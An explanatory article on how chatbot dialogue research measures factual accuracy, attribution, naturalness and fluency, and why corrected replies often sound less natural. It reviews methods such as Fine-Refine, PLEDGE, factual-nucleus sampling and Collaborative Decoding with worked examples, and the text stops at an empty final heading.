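# Fluency and factual accuracy in open-domain dialogue: the trade-off and the feedback that combines both

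## What do factual accuracy, fluency and context maintenance mean in a conversation?

Open-domain dialogue is conversation on any subject, with no fixed task such as booking a ticket. Chatbots hold such conversations using large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word. Their replies read well even when they contain falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Correcting these falsehoods often makes a reply sound a little less like something a person would say. Chen, Gan and Purver (2026) measured both the gain in accuracy and the loss in naturalness from *Fine-Refine*, a method that has a model check and rewrite its own replies.

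Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have just finished *Frankenstein* and asks who wrote it. The chatbot answers: "Mary Shelley wrote it! She was a Londoner, born in 1797, and she published it in 1820. It's still the best novel for a stormy night." The answer is friendly, on topic and mostly right, but the novel came out in 1818. The wrong date is a hallucination, and the reader can't detect it from the wording.

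### Factuality and attribution

Factuality is whether what a reply says about the world is true, judged against outside evidence. Attribution, which some papers call faithfulness, is whether the particular document the model received supports the reply. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) sets a strict standard for attribution. The evidence must support the entire reply, and an unsupported statement fails even if it is true.

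A statement can be true without being attributable, or the reverse. If the chatbot's document was an encyclopaedia entry that names the novel's author but gives no details of her life, then "born in 1797" is true but unattributable. If the entry had misprinted the publication date as 1820, the chatbot's date would be attributable but false.

Dziri and colleagues also needed a place for replies such as "I don't know about that", which make no claim to check. They put these in a separate "generic" category, on the grounds that acknowledgements and admissions of ignorance are ordinary parts of a conversation and shouldn't count as heavily against a system as a misleading claim. Of the roughly 12,000 machine-written replies that their annotators sorted, 70% were not fully attributable, 23.5% were, and about 6% were generic. (The models behind those replies were small ones such as GPT-2, so the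 proportions say little about present chatbots. The categories have aged better.)

### Scoring a reply fact by fact

Most of the *Frankenstein* reply is right, so a single verdict of "true" or "false" fits it badly. The usual remedy is to split a reply into atomic units, the smallest factual statements it contains, and judge each one separately. Splitting into sentences is too coarse, because a single sentence often contains several facts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

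A verifier, usually another language model with passages from Wikipedia in front of it, then gives each unit a factual label. "Supports" means that the evidence backs the unit, "Refutes" that the evidence contradicts it, and "Not Enough Information" that the evidence settles nothing either way. The *Frankenstein* reply comes out like this:

| Atomic unit | Label |
|---|---|
| Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. | Supports |
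| Mary Shelley was a Londoner. | Supports |
| Mary Shelley was born in 1797. | Supports |
| Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1820. | Refutes |
| *Frankenstein* is the best novel for a stormy night. | Not Enough Information |

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Augmentation*, turned such labels into two numbers. Write $S$, $R$ and $N$ for the number of units with each label. The dialogue fact score is the share of supported units among those that the verifier could settle, and the Not Enough Information Proportion (NEIP) is the share that it could not:

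$$\text{dialogue fact score} = \frac{S}{S+R} \qquad\qquad \text{NEIP} = \frac{N}{S+R+N}$$

With three units supported, one refuted and one unverifiable, the fact score is 3/4, or 75%, and NEIP is 1/5, or 20%.

Both numbers are based on FActScore, which Min and colleagues built for long texts such as biographies. FActScore is the share of all facts that are supported, so the same reply would get 3/5, or 60%. For any one reply, FActScore equals the dialogue fact score multiplied by (1 − NEIP).

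The change of denominator matters because the dialogue fact score leaves out unverifiable units. Suppose the chatbot adds three invented details about Shelley's writing habits that no source mentions. The dialogue fact score stays at 75%, but NEIP rises from 20% to 50% and FActScore drops from 60% to 37.5%. A high fact score therefore means little without the NEIP. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, G-Retriever, a system that draws on a database of linked facts, had a fact score of 84.79% on one test set with a NEIP of 62.65%, so the fact score left out more than three-fifths of its units.

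NEIP is also ambiguous. The verifier's instructions assign "Not Enough Information" to opinions and questions as well as to factual claims without evidence, so the remark about stormy nights gets the same label as a fabricated anecdote. Chen and colleagues treat a lower NEIP as better. That is surely right for the anecdote but doubtful for the remark, for much the same reason that Dziri and colleagues treat generic replies separately.

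It is also hard to distinguish "Refutes" from "Not Enough Information". In a pilot study, Dziri and colleagues tried to separate replies that contradict the evidence from replies that merely go beyond it, but gave up because annotators could not make the distinction well. The annotators judged whole replies, and atomic units are probably easier to judge, but the dialogue fact score depends on that distinction.

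Chen and colleagues' verifier also differs from FActScore in that it reads the dialogue history along with the Wikipedia passages. FActScore checks the generated text without any dialogue history, which works for a biography but not for chat. In their example, a conversation about the actress Diane Lane, a reply contains the unit "She also stars in The Land of Girls", which nobody can check without knowing who "she" is. The verifier may also accept the history as evidence, so a chatbot that repeats a user's mistake could in principle receive a "Supports" for it.

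Some features of the older measure carry over unchanged. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact counts equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Because facts count equally, naming the wrong author lowers the chatbot's score no more than getting the author's birth year wrong. "Supported" means supported by a chosen source, here Wikipedia. Min and colleagues preferred this definition to any claim about truth in general. The measure captures precision but not recall. It gives the share of stated facts that the source supports and ignores omitted facts, so a chatbot that answered only "Mary Shelley wrote it" would score 100%.

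### Naturalness, context maintenance and fluency

None of this concerns how the reply sounds. For that, much of the field relies on rating scales from Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, a study of how to evaluate dialogue automatically. Six dialogue researchers rated replies on several qualities, two of which matter most here. "Natural" is whether a person could plausibly have said the reply. "Maintains Context" is whether the reply is a valid continuation of the conversation so far. Both run from 1 to 3:

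| Score | Natural | Maintains Context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unnatural | Ignores the conversation or changes the subject drastically |
| 2 | Strange, though not entirely unnatural | Acknowledges the conversation in a limited or generic way, then shifts the subject |
| 3 | Natural | Stays on the subject and clearly takes up what came before |

Raters were instructed to judge each quality separately, and the same reply can score differently on each. One sample reply, "i think it 's funny that the soviet union sent a spacecraft to venus", gets a 3 for naturalness but a 1 for context as a response to someone who has just said that their religion has no star signs and asked "how about you".

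Neither scale measures whether the reply is true. A third scale, "Uses Knowledge", measures only whether the reply uses a fact that the raters could see. The *Frankenstein* reply could get full marks for naturalness and context despite its wrong date, and correcting the date would not raise either score.

Human replies average less than a perfect 3. In one of the two collections of conversations, the original human replies averaged 2.72 on both scales, and replies that people wrote afresh for the study averaged 2.92 and 2.93. The best machine output in that collection, from a small 2020 model, averaged 2.08 and 2.13. Later studies often use a language model to rate replies, so their averages may not be comparable with these.

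Fluency is how well-formed and easy to read the wording is, which makes it narrower than naturalness. Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a clear example of a reply that isn't fluent. When asked for the population of Montevideo, one system copied an entry from its database and replied "Montevideo, population, 309331". By contrast, "Mary Shelley is the author of the novel Frankenstein. The year of birth of Mary Shelley is 1797." is fluent because both sentences are grammatical, but it isn't natural because hardly anyone would say it to a friend.

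These terms overlap in some papers. The 2025 paper's human raters judged grammar and natural sound together as "fluency", while Chen and colleagues in the *Fine-Refine* experiments use the Natural rating as a proxy for fluency and the Maintains Context rating as a proxy for coherence. Chen and colleagues also use "fluency" to mean perplexity, which a computer can calculate without human raters.

### Perplexity

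Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, word by word, according to a language model. For a text $W$ of $N$ words, it is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, scaled for length by taking the $N$th root:

$$\text{PPL}(W) = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. Take a four-word reply whose words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words at each step. (Real models work with fragments of words, which changes nothing in the arithmetic.)

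Researchers usually treat lower perplexity as a sign of higher fluency because garbled text is improbable, but fluent text can be improbable too. If the last word of the reply has a probability of 1/2048 instead of 1/8 because it is a rare surname, the perplexity rises from 4 to 16, though the grammar is just as good. Perplexity also depends on the model used to calculate it, so values from models with different vocabularies are not comparable. The *Fine-Refine* experiments use GPT-2, a model from 2019.

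### Trade-offs between two scores

Suppose each chatbot gets one score for accuracy and another for naturalness. One chatbot is better than another by these measures if it scores higher on one and at least as high on the other. A trade-off exists when the only way to raise one score is to lower the other.

A comparison of different chatbots may show no trade-off between accuracy and naturalness, because a stronger model can be better at both than a weaker one. Each chatbot might still lose some naturalness whenever its developers adjust it for accuracy, and a plot of many systems can hide this loss.

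To rank systems that are each better at something, researchers often combine the two scores into one. The ordinary average is a poor choice if one cares about balance. Put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and take three chatbots, with accuracy first: 0.70 and 0.80, 0.90 and 0.60, 1.00 and 0.50. All three average 0.75. The harmonic mean separates them:

$$H = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean $H$ gives about 0.75, 0.72 and 0.67. It averages the reciprocals $1/a$ and $1/b$ and then inverts the result. A small score has a large reciprocal, so the weaker score has more influence on $H$. $H$ never exceeds twice the weaker score, however high the stronger one is. A chatbot with perfect accuracy and a naturalness of 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

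The formula treats accuracy and naturalness as equally important, which is a value judgement. It also needs both on a common scale, and two analysts who convert the same ratings differently could rank the same chatbots differently. Mapping the range from 1 to 3 onto 0 to 1 turns a naturalness rating of 2.8 into 0.90, while dividing by 3 turns it into 0.93. For a rating of 1, the worst possible, the two methods give 0 and 0.33.

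### The two test sets

The *Fine-Refine* experiments use two test sets. One comes from *HybriDialogue* (Nakamura, Levy and colleagues, 2022), in which crowd workers played both sides of conversations that break a complicated question into simpler ones, with answers from Wikipedia text and tables. Its 243 test conversations contain 1,111 turns to score. The other has 1,973 test cases and comes from *OpenDialKG* (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019), in which pairs of crowd workers recommended films and books or chatted about sport and music, choosing what to mention from a database of linked facts.

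## Why can a more accurate reply sound less natural?

One exchange from the *Fine-Refine* experiments begins with a user asking what the decan is. The chatbot explains that the decan are 36 small groups of stars used in ancient Egyptian astronomy, and the user asks how many signs there are. The chatbot's first answer was "There are 36 signs in the decan, each representing a group of stars." After checking and rewriting, the answer became "There are 36 decans, each representing a group of stars." Chen and colleagues report these scores for the two versions:

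| Reply | Dialogue fact score | Maintains Context | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 2.99 | 2.56 |
| Rewritten | 1 | 2.04 | 2.02 |

The verifier rejected the claim that there are 36 signs in the decan. According to Chen and colleagues, removing the hallucinated part made the reply less natural, so factuality and dialogue quality conflict.

There is another way to read it. The number was right all along, and what changed was the noun. The user asked about "signs", and the corrected reply never mentions them, which leaves the user to work out that decans are the answer. This explains why context maintenance fell by almost a full point, since that scale measures whether a reply takes up what came before. A reply such as "36, though they're called decans rather than signs" would have been accurate and kept the user's word. (Nobody scored that reply.)

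A more accurate reply may sound less natural because accuracy itself reduces naturalness, or because the correction was clumsy. A more skilful editor could avoid the loss only in the second case. One exchange isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but researchers have tested some explanations of such losses by changing one factor and measuring the effect on the replies.

### Evidence and conversation history

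A chatbot that answers from a document should stick to the evidence and continue the conversation. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) tested whether these goals compete in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*. They call a reply's fit with the conversation "specificity", which is close to context maintenance.

In one experiment, researchers trained T5, a small language model, on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one crowd worker (the "wizard") can read Wikipedia passages and the other asks questions. At test time, they deleted some words from either the conversation history or the evidence and left the other input intact. Deleting words from the history raised the attribution of the replies and lowered their specificity. Deleting words from the evidence did the opposite. Because the model stayed the same, this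 is direct evidence that attribution and specificity compete, at least for this model and these scores.

The scores are automatic. For attribution, a second model estimates how likely the evidence is to entail the reply. For specificity, DialoGPT, a conversational model, estimates how probable the reply is as the next turn. Either score is easy to maximise alone. Copying the evidence word for word gives excellent attribution, and ignoring it and using DialoGPT's own reply gives excellent specificity. Chawla and colleagues used these two systems to set the ends of their scales, so copying scores 1 for attribution and 0 for specificity, DialoGPT scores the reverse, and both have a harmonic mean of 0.

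They also tested an existing method for raising attribution. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, had put short codes in front of each training example to describe the human reply: whether it used the first person, how many of its words came from the evidence, and whether the evidence entailed it. The model learns what kind of reply goes with each code. When the system is in use, the codes are always set to "no first person", "high overlap" and "entailed". Nothing in the codes describes the conversation. Chawla and colleagues compared this system with ordinary T5, first by automatic scores and then with human raters, who judged 100 examples, three raters to each:

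| System | Attribution (automatic) | Specificity (automatic) | Attribution (human) | Specificity (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.639 | 0.385 | 0.880 | 0.761 |
| T5 with control codes | 0.862 | 0.297 | 0.907 | 0.718 |

Both the human and the automatic scores show attribution rising and specificity falling, but the differences in the human ratings are small. Each human figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gain in attribution could easily be noise, and the loss of specificity is a little under twice the standard error of the difference if the ratings are independent. The automatic differences are larger, but there is reason to distrust them too. The wizards' own replies scored only 0.189 for attribution and 0.297 for specificity, both worse than ordinary T5. The automatic measure of conversational fit is missing something about conversation, since it ranks people below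 a small language model.

Chawla and colleagues hoped that planning would help. In their system, PLEDGE ("plan, edit, generate"), the model writes a short plan before it writes the reply. The plan lists keywords, properties such as the reply's emotion and closeness to the evidence, or both. A separate editor can then revise the plan to make it more like those behind high-scoring replies. The editor learned from the plans behind the best and worst 30% of training replies, ranked by their combined automatic scores.

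Editing raised the planning systems' automatic scores but not their human ratings. Ordinary T5 had an automatic harmonic mean of 0.481. The planning systems started between 0.455 and 0.466 and reached 0.479 to 0.490 after nine edits. In the human ratings, the keyword system fell from 0.822 to 0.811, the property system stayed at 0.787, and the system with both fell from 0.792 to 0.776. The keyword system without editing had the best human result, but its lead over ordinary T5 (0.816) was not significant. Chawla and colleagues suspect that the editor learned quirks of the automatic scores. Its replies tended to be shorter and blander, and DialoGPT gives short, bland phrases a high probability. The team leaves open whether planning can ease the trade-off.

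Training can have an effect similar to that of artificially deleting words from the input. *CHARP* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo et al., 2024) studied models trained on FaithDial, a version of Wizard of Wikipedia in which annotators had rewritten the replies to remove whatever the evidence didn't support. These models hardly ever hallucinate by FaithDial's own measure. Removing the whole conversation history at test time made one model's replies slightly more similar to the evidence (from 80.5 to 82.1 on a 100-point scale) and reduced the detected hallucination rate from 0.3% to zero. The replies became less similar to the human ones, but a model trained with only the latest turn of each conversation did almost as well as one trained with the whole conversation. The training data gave the models little reason to use the earlier turns.

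Ghaddar and colleagues then wrote 1,080 pairs of test questions for which the conversation does matter. One version of each question relies on a detail from earlier in the conversation, and the other repeats that detail. In one example of the first kind, a user whose sister is a baker in France wonders whether she could work in a different country. The evidence mentions 34,000 bakeries in France and about 10,000 in Germany, so a good reply suggests Germany. A model trained on FaithDial recited both figures, although the user had already ruled out France.

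The most useful comparison is between two versions of the same model, Llama-2-7B. One had been trained on FaithDial, and the other had only three examples in its prompt. Human annotators sorted their replies to the harder questions as follows:

| Reply | Trained on FaithDial | Three examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 27% | 13% |
| Answers, but adds unsupported information | 0% | 37% |
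| Repeats all the evidence, relevant or not | 35% | 9% |
| Repeats only the irrelevant evidence | 19% | 0% |
| Professes ignorance, then recites the evidence | 13% | 0% |
| Combines facts wrongly | 5% | 9% |
| Wrong in some other way, such as severe hallucination | 1% | 32% |

After training on FaithDial, models almost stopped inventing information, but they recited it instead and addressed what the user had asked less often. The first two rows together give the share of replies that did address it, which was 50% without the training and 27% with it. This is consistent with Ghaddar and colleagues' conclusion that the training makes models disregard the conversation, even though it also doubled the share of correct answers.

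FaithDial's hallucination detector missed the problem because it compares the reply only with the evidence. It flagged 16% of the correct replies people wrote for these questions, but only 0.6% of the replies from one of the weak models. "She could try moving to Germany" is a sensible reply to the baker's sibling, but the suggestion isn't in the evidence. A developer who used this detector to choose between systems would pick the one that recites the evidence.

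Context-aware decoding is another way to increase the influence of the evidence, and it requires no training. It calculates each next word's probability with and without the evidence and exaggerates the difference. Yang, Si and Lin (2025) tested it in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*. On FaithDial conversations, the share of Llama-2-7B's replies that a judge model rated faithful rose from 86.9% to 90.4%, but similarity in meaning between reply and conversation fell from 57.3 to 52.8, and a score for using the evidence without copying it fell from 30.0 to 21.7.

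Deleting input, changing the training data and reweighting the evidence word by word all improve attribution but make replies fit the conversation less well. Competition between the evidence and the conversation is the best-supported explanation of this loss. It also fits the second reading of the decan exchange, where a word from the evidence displaced the user's. However, all these experiments concern attribution to a given passage. *Fine-Refine* retrieves its evidence after writing a first reply, so the competition may work differently there.

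### Opinions, greetings and admissions of ignorance

Much of what people say in conversation can't be checked. In the Wizard of Wikipedia training data, the people playing the wizard had a Wikipedia passage in front of them and instructions to use it, but they still added remarks about their own lives. Rashkin and colleagues found the first person in 44% of the wizards' replies, and a classifier judged that the evidence entailed only 23% of all the wizards' replies. Dziri and colleagues cite analyses of three such collections in which more than 60% of the human replies were not attributable.

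Making a model's replies more attributable therefore makes them less like the way these people talk. Rashkin and colleagues tested part of this by using the "no first person" code on its own. The share of T5's replies without "I" or "my" rose from 49.8% to 99.4%, and the share that the classifier labelled as entailed by the evidence rose from 44.4% to 65.1%, even though the code doesn't mention the evidence. Some of that gain must come from removing invented facts, because Rashkin and colleagues count a chatbot's "I love dogs, too!" as a hallucination. They didn't ask people how natural the replies sounded with this code alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the code made them sound less natural.

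NEIP could create the same pressure, since it counts opinions along with unsupported inventions. Chen and colleagues' instructions allow only complete sentences to be split into units, so "Great choice!" may not be counted, but "I loved that book too" would be. In the *Frankenstein* reply, deleting the remark about a stormy night lowers NEIP from 20% to 0% and leaves the fact score at 75%. The reply has improved by these two measures, but it still gives the wrong date and has lost its only friendly sentence.

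Whether this happens in practice is unknown. *Fine-Refine* does lower NEIP, but Chen and colleagues report it as a total, without saying how many of the vanished units were opinions and how many were fabrications. Someone could find out by sorting the deleted units by hand. (Deletion can also make a reply more accurate by making it less informative, a neighbouring trade-off that Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, train models to manage.)

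Making a reply follow the evidence more closely can also remove an admission of ignorance, as in one example from the PLEDGE study. A user asked whether iguanas have teeth and whether their bite hurts. The only evidence provided was that iguanas vary in length. From the unedited plan, the model replied that it wasn't sure, but did know that iguanas vary in length. The editor then changed the plan from "personal" to "objective" and from "not entailed" to "entailed", and the reply became "yes, they can range in length, including their tail". The new reply is closer to the evidence, but it is misleading because it drops the admission of uncertainty and answers "yes" to a question about teeth and bites, which the evidence doesn't address.

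Dziri and colleagues guard against this with a separate "generic" category. Chawla and colleagues similarly instructed human raters to check only statements about the outside world. Those raters did not penalize a system for a remark like "I want to see that movie", which would probably have lowered its automatic entailment score. This may be one reason the human raters found smaller differences in attribution between systems.

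A more systematic remedy is to decide what needs checking before checking it. Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, proposed sorting the sentences of a reply into four types:

- agreement, disagreement and interjections
- suggestions and advice
- subjective opinions and personal experiences, thoughts or feelings
- objective information

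Only the last type would go to the fact checker. Kamei and colleagues argue that removing everything without a basis in the evidence makes a dialogue less attractive. They took sentences from FaithDial's conversations, had three crowd workers label each one, and kept the 1,317 on which at least two agreed. After training on 1,000 of these, the best model correctly classified 88% of the rest as needing a check or not. Without such training, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 classified most sentences as not needing one.

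In one of its mistakes, the trained model exempted a sentence from checking even though it contained a factual claim. The sentence began "I don't know, but bamboo is the fastest growing plant in the world", followed by a guess that there was plenty of it around. The model may have exempted it because of the hedge at the start. Sorting atomic units instead of sentences would presumably help when a sentence mixes factual claims with guesses.

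It wouldn't help with the harder question of which sentences deserve exemption. In another sentence, the speaker says their low back pain usually improves within a few weeks if they take things easy. The crowd workers exempted it as personal experience, which is reasonable when the speaker is a person. But a chatbot has no back pain to report, and a user might take the sentence as medical advice, so it is harder to excuse than an opinion about a novel. Rashkin and colleagues would count it as a hallucination. That seems the better rule for a chatbot, although it excludes much of what makes small talk sound human.

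Kamei and colleagues left for later work whether their classifier makes actual dialogue both factual and attractive. The idea that checking removes opinions and hedges is therefore only partly tested. Removing the first person raises attribution scores, but we can only guess how much of the loss in naturalness comes from the missing remarks.

### Random word choice

Some of the conflict between accuracy and variety comes from how a program picks words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate rule chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, collects the most probable words until their probabilities add up to a threshold *p*, then draws one at random, weighted by probability.

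Suppose the text so far is "Barack Obama was born in" and the model gives 1961 a probability of 0.7, 1962 a probability of 0.15 and 1960 a probability of 0.1. With *p* = 0.9, all three years are in the pool, and the program picks a wrong one about a quarter of the time (0.25/0.95). With *p* = 0.6, only 1961 is in the pool. The same randomness does no harm where many different next words would be acceptable.

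Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, turned this observation into a method called factual-nucleus sampling. They supposed that randomness does more damage late in a sentence, when the earlier words have narrowed down what can truthfully follow. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the writer to nothing false, but the next few words can. So they lowered the threshold as each sentence went on. For the $t$th word of a sentence (strictly, the $t$th word fragment), the threshold is

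$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $p$ is the starting threshold, $\lambda$ is a decay factor below 1, and $\omega$ is a floor that preserves some randomness. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.9 for the first word, 0.81 for the second and 0.59 for the fifth, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 after a full stop.

To test the rule, Lee and colleagues had a model with 1.3 billion parameters continue factual sentences. They counted the names in each continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, and they measured variety and repetition:

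| Rule | Names not in the article | Variety (distinct four-word sequences) | Repetitive endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Only the selection rule differs between the rows, so randomness does cause factual errors. Factual-nucleus sampling avoids most of the extra errors while keeping much of the variety. With the decay alone, 30.7% of continuations ended in repetition, and returning to 0.9 at each new sentence cut this to 10.3%. The method is still less varied than ordinary nucleus sampling, but Lee and colleagues consider this acceptable where facts matter.

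The result's implications for naturalness are less clear. The variety score compares ten continuations of the same prompt, and greedy decoding produces the same text all ten times, so it could hardly have scored above 0.1. A user who reads only one continuation can't notice this lack of variety. Repetition is a more serious problem because it spoils even a single text. In one example, a much larger model under greedy decoding kept repeating a sentence about lung cancer statistics. But these models had no conversational training and were continuing encyclopaedic sentences, so a chatbot's short replies may not have the same problems.

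Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on FaithDial conversations with Llama-2-7B, and factual-nucleus sampling again fell between the other two methods. The judge model classified 86.9% of replies as faithful under greedy decoding, 82.0% under factual-nucleus sampling and 79.7% under nucleus sampling. Word variety rose in the same order, from 31.4 to 34.1 to 35.6. The similarity between reply and conversation was practically the same for all three, at 57.2 or 57.3, so in this test more randomness widened the vocabulary without making replies fit the conversation better.

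Random sampling also reduced faithfulness less in larger models. Yang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with top-k sampling, which draws from a fixed number of the most probable words, in three Qwen2.5 models. Sampling lowered faithfulness by 5.1 percentage points in the model with 3 billion parameters, 2.5 points in the 7-billion model and 0.3 points in the 14-billion model.

Their own method, Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), seeks variety from a different source. At each step the model scores every possible next word twice, once with the evidence $k$ and once with only the conversation $x$, and CoDe mixes the two sets of scores:

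$$p(y_t) = \text{softmax}\big[\alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, k, y_{<t}) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

A logit is the model's raw score for a word, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the words written so far. Context-aware decoding uses the same two calculations to magnify the effect of the evidence, while CoDe uses the conversation-only scores to soften it. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the model is more confident with the evidence than without it, and when the two sets of probabilities disagree, since disagreement may mean that the model has learned something false. At CoDe's best reported setting, $\alpha$ is 0.75 when the two sets agree exactly. CoDe then favours words that are close to the evidence in meaning or that draw heavily on it, and always picks the top-scoring word.

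With CoDe, the share of faithful replies rose to 90.8%, and word variety matched nucleus sampling at 35.6. Five annotators compared replies to 200 conversations, and for naturalness they favoured CoDe 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding and 1.9 times as often as nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling did worse against CoDe than greedy decoding did, which is some evidence that random variety doesn't sound natural to people, though an indirect comparison can't prove it.

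The results support a milder claim than the paper's title, which promises to break the trade-off. CoDe beats greedy decoding on faithfulness and variety, but its score for using evidence without copying (29.9) is no better than greedy decoding's (30.0) and well below nucleus sampling's (34.3). When Yang and colleagues removed the step that favours words close to the evidence, copying decreased, and faithfulness also fell from 90.8% to 85.5%. Evidence and conversation therefore still compete within the method, though improving one sacrifices less of the other than before.

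The effect of random word choice is well tested, but it cannot explain the decan exchange or the average losses in the *Fine-Refine* experiments. Chen and colleagues used the same sampling settings for every method, so the rewritten replies were no less random than the originals.

### Editing fact by fact

The sentences in a reply refer back to each other, and a phrase such as "among others" depends on the words before it. An editor that works through separate verdicts on each fact can correct them all and still break these connections.

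In Chen and colleagues' illustration of their method, a user asks how many participating teams the chatbot can name from the 2012 Campeonato Baiano, the football championship of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The first reply says that 16 teams took part and that notable ones included Bahia, Cuiabá Esporte Clube and Esporte Clube Bahia, "among others". Cuiabá is a club from another state, and Bahia appears twice under different names. The refined reply keeps the number 16 and adds, "Some of the notable teams included Bahia." This removes the false team, but the sentence is still worded as a list, with a plural subject and only one item. A person would have written "Bahia was one of them" or found a second team. The reply also names only one team, although the user had asked for names.

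Splitting also separates pronouns from the names they refer to, as with the "she" in the Diane Lane example. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in training data and addressed it by putting the title of the Wikipedia article in front of every sentence. That works for a machine that processes facts one at a time, but repeating the subject's name in every sentence of a reply to a friend sounds stilted.

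Chawla and colleagues observe that methods that alter a finished reply often make changes that don't fit the conversation, so PLEDGE edits the plan and lets the model write a new reply. But they didn't compare the two approaches, and their human raters saw no benefit from editing plans.

The closest thing to a test of whether piecemeal editing makes replies less natural is a comparison in the *Fine-Refine* experiments. For one round of rewriting, Chen and colleagues gave some models feedback on the whole reply instead of on each unit. With Mistral-7B on the HybriDialogue test set, this produced a naturalness score of 2.919, against 2.876 for the full unit-by-unit feedback. That is the direction we would expect if piecemeal editing did harm. But the fact score was also lower, at 77.87 against 78.99, so the whole-reply version may have sounded better simply because it changed less.

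Splitting may not have to do damage, however. The model that rewrites the reply is given the conversation and the complete original along with the verdicts, so it can repair a sentence after removing a fact. Whether it does so may depend mostly on how well it writes. To isolate the effect of splitting, an experimenter would have to give the same verdicts in two forms, as a list of separate units and as a note on the whole reply, and compare the naturalness of rewrites that fixed the same errors. Broken links between sentences are a plausible cause of the loss, supported by good examples but not yet tested directly.

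## How does feedback combine factual labels with fluency scores?

In *Fine-Refine*, the model that rewrites a reply first receives a short text listing the reply's atomic units, each with a factual label and a fluency score. Only this text combines accuracy and fluency. No formula merges them into a total, so the rewriting model has to resolve any conflict between them.

### One round of Fine-Refine

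Chen and colleagues use the same language model to split the reply, check the pieces and rewrite the whole. They tried Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in this role.

The model first splits the reply into atomic units. Its prompt includes two worked examples, which a keyword search called BM25 picks from a handwritten collection as the best matches for the reply.

For each unit, a search program called Contriever then retrieves the four best-matching passages from a copy of Wikipedia. The query is the whole conversation plus the unit, so a unit about "the tournament" can still lead to the right article. Contriever compares texts by meaning, so a passage can match without sharing the query's words. Chen and colleagues rely on outside evidence partly because earlier researchers had concluded that language models can't correct themselves without it.

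The model reads the conversation, the unit and the four passages, then reasons step by step before labeling the unit Supports, Refutes or Not Enough Information. The method keeps only the label, because Chen and colleagues think the reasoning would make the feedback much longer and add noise, with little benefit for specific edits.

GPT-2 calculates the perplexity of each unit, and a formula turns the perplexities into fluency scores. If $q_i$ is the perplexity of unit $i$ and $Q$ is the set of perplexities for all the units in the reply, the fluency score is

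$$e_i = 1 - \frac{q_i - \min(Q)}{\max(Q) - \min(Q) + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The unit with the lowest perplexity gets a score of 1, the unit with the highest perplexity gets almost exactly 0, and the rest fall in between.

The last step before rewriting is to put everything into one piece of text:

$$S = T \oplus F \oplus E$$

$T$ is the list of units, $F$ their factual labels and $E$ their fluency scores. The circled plus sign means joining text, not addition. The model then receives the conversation, the current reply, the feedback $S$ and an instruction to use the feedback to improve the reply.

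### A worked example

The football reply about the 2012 Campeonato Baiano splits into four units. The table gives them in simplified wording, with labels and perplexities made up for illustration:

| Atomic unit | Label | Perplexity | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2012 Campeonato Baiano had 16 teams. | Supports | 60 | 0.75 |
| Bahia was a notable team. | Supports | 40 | 1 |
| Cuiabá Esporte Clube was a notable team. | Refutes | 120 | 0 |
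| Esporte Clube Bahia was a notable team. | Supports | 80 | 0.5 |

For the unit about the 16 teams, the calculation is 1 − (60 − 40)/(120 − 40) = 0.75, ignoring $\epsilon$. The feedback would then read roughly like this:

> The 2012 Campeonato Baiano had 16 teams. (Fact: Supports, Fluency score: 0.75)
>
> Bahia was a notable team. (Fact: Supports, Fluency score: 1)
>
> Cuiabá Esporte Clube was a notable team. (Fact: Refutes, Fluency score: 0)
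>
> Esporte Clube Bahia was a notable team. (Fact: Supports, Fluency score: 0.5)

The feedback identifies Cuiabá as a mistake. It doesn't indicate that Bahia appears twice, because each unit that mentions Bahia is correct on its own and the feedback doesn't cover relations between units. The rewriting model could still detect the repetition, since it also has the original reply.

The last three units are identical except for the names, but their fluency scores range from 0 to 1. Although real perplexities would differ from these, the fluency score in a list like this mostly ranks the names by how predictable they are to GPT-2. A club that did take part could score as badly as Cuiabá if its name were as rare.

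### What rescaling does to the fluency score

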